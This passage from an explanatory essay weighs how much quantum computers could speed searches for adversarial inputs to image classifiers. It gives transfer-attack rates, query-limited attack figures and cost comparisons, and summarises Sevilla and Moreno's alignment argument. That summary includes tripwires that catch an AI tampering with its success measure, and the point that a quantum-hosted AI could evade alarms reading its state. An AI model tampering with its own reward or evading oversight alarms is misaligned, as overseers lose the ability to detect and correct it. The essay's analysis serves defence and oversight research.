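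Combining networks may slow a Grover search much less than using a longer key would. Suppose a service runs two networks and rejects any image on which they disagree, and random changes fool each network once in a million tries. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a trillion tries, and the search would grow from 785 rounds to 785,000, as it would with a longer key. But transfer attacks work because failures aren't independent. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, 36.5% of the images made with ten plain gradient steps against ResNet-50 also fooled VGG-16. If the same share applied to random failures, both networks would fail together about once in 2.7 million tries, and the search would take only 1,300 rounds. Requiring both networks to give the same wrong label would make it somewhat longer.

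A proof of robustness still holds against quantum attackers, because a faster search can't find an adversarial input if none exists within the budget. In randomized smoothing, adding more noise can protect against larger changes, but it also makes the network less accurate, whereas lengthening an encryption key doesn't affect the decrypted message.

### Smaller inputs, query limits and randomness

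Developers can sometimes restrict what the network accepts. If a form has only forty yes-or-no fields, a thousand processor cores could run every possible input through a network the size of the small digit classifier in about ten hours, leaving nothing for an attacker to discover. Removing ten fields would cut the classical test by a factor of 1,024 but a quantum search by a factor of only 32, so shrinking the input space helps the classical tester more. Free text and photographs can't be restricted this far.

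Query limits don't affect a search on a surrogate, because the search sends no queries to the service. They make it harder to train a good surrogate and to test many of the resulting inputs on the real target. If each input has a 7.5% chance of transferring, as in the table's weakest case, an attacker who is allowed to send ten has a 54% chance that at least one works, if the attempts are independent. Limits would also have to be strict to stop Square Attack, which needed at most 11 queries for half of the photographs it tried on ResNet-50.

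Randomness can help by leaving the attacker unsure which network to prepare for. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the developer chooses whether to defend the target network and the attacker chooses whether to use a defended surrogate. With one of the stronger attacks on ImageNet, the target's error rates were as follows:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
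|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the developer always uses a defended network, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and causes a 36.4% error rate. If the developer secretly uses an undefended network 21.5% of the time, defended and undefended surrogates both cause a 36.1% error rate, and the attacker can't do better. This lowers the error rate by only about a third of a percentage point, though Fenaux and colleagues suspect that mixing several different defences would help more. An attacker with a quantum computer faces the same uncertainty, because a faster search doesn't reveal which network will receive the input.

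### Spending the same money on classical tests

Nobody sells time on a large error-corrected quantum computer, so any price is a forecast. At the prices estimated in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, a single Grover round on ResNet-50 would cost about $8 million if each Toffoli gate counts as one operation. That would pay for about 10¹⁵ classical tests at the GPU's peak speed.

The gap is smaller for the small digit classifier. A quantum search over forty pixels for one failure would take 824,000 rounds and cost about $824,000. Testing all 1.1 trillion combinations on a graphics card would cost about 11 cents, and would also prove that no failure exists if none turned up. The price of quantum gates would have to fall by a factor of more than seven million for the two methods to cost the same. Until then, developers would do better to spend their testing money on classical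 attacks, verification and people who try to break the model.

### Sevilla and Moreno's argument

Sevilla and Moreno reached a similar conclusion in 2019 about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They argue that researchers can treat a quantum computer as a black box that speeds up certain calculations. They say alignment research mostly lacks precise statements of its problems, and they knew of no case in which quantum computing had supplied one, only cases in which it had helped solve precisely stated problems faster.

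This argument applies only partly to the search for adversarial inputs, because for an image classifier the problem is already precise. The loss is a number, the budget is a set of allowed changes to the image, and a failure is a wrong label. The argument applies better to chatbots. Before the search can start, someone has to define a harmful reply well enough for a program to recognise it, and a quantum computer can't help with that.

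Sevilla and Moreno name some possible exceptions. One is informed oversight, in which an overseer checks the behaviour of a more capable system. If the overseer has a quantum computer and the system doesn't, the overseer could run checks that the system can't. A tester who factors RSA-2048 to trigger a hidden failure would be using this kind of advantage. But the advantage disappears if the system also gets access to a quantum computer, and Sevilla and Moreno doubt that anyone could reliably prevent this.

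Another exception is tripwires, which are alarms that go off when a system tampers with the measure of its own success. An AI system running on a quantum computer could evade alarms that read its internal state, because measuring that state disturbs it. Sevilla and Moreno suggest building the alarm into the computation, as a qubit that changes if tampering occurs in any branch of the superposition. Amplitude estimation would then check whether the qubit had changed. This could be slow, since detecting tampering that has a total probability of one in a trillion would take on the order of a million runs. The proposal concerns AI systems that run on quantum hardware, not the testing of classical networks.

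Some readers thought this approach missed more important effects. One argued online that quantum annealing would matter more than Grover's algorithm, because faster optimisation could change which kinds of machine learning succeed. Sevilla replied that he expected annealing to bring no larger speedup than Grover-like methods, and that even a quadratic speedup shrinks when users divide the work among many machines. Annealers' results on robustness problems so far support his scepticism. Another reader suggested that knowledge of quantum computing might improve forecasts of AI progress. Sevilla agreed, but saw little point in pursuing this without some confidence that quantum computers would arrive before transformative AI and become a core part of it.

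In a third question, a reader asked whether a quantum computer could estimate what share of many similar AI agents would choose a given action, which is close to measuring a failure rate. Moreno answered that it probably could, perhaps with a quadratic gain in precision, but that running the agents on graphics cards would be simpler. Seven years later, his advice still holds for estimating how often a network fails.

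### What policy papers and security agencies recommend

Mohan's *Policy considerations at the intersection of Quantum Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Montreal research institute Mila, states that quadratic quantum speedups are not enough for practical applications unless other improvements overcome the overheads, and it warns governments against hype. It also reports the argument that quantum computers will be most practical for heavy calculations on small amounts of data. The search for adversarial inputs fits that description, except that the network can be large.

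Mohan's paper discusses risks including code-breaking, surveillance with quantum sensors and the concentration of power, but not adversarial inputs. It recommends research into post-quantum cryptography to protect AI models, and a task force of government, industry and academia to assess emerging threats. Post-quantum cryptography would address the theft of model weights by attackers who can break today's encryption. Developers can start adopting it now because standards already exist. A task force could usefully track the speed of error-corrected gates, which matters more for search than the number of qubits.

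Security agencies have written far more about quantum computers and encryption than about quantum computers and AI. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has commissioned two studies on the latter, which it summarises in *Quantum Machine Learning*. The first, from 2022, examined attacks on quantum models and the use of quantum models to detect spam and malware. It also tested whether a quantum spam filter might resist manipulated inputs better than a classical one. The second, published in 2025 by Lorenz, Thürck and colleagues, tested attacks on quantum models, including some that exploit noise or the way software translates a circuit for a particular machine. According to BSI's summary, both studies treat quantum models as the target or as a defensive tool, and neither deals with using a quantum computer to search for failures in a classical network. BSI says quantum machine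 learning has no practical relevance yet, but expects significant progress in the coming years.
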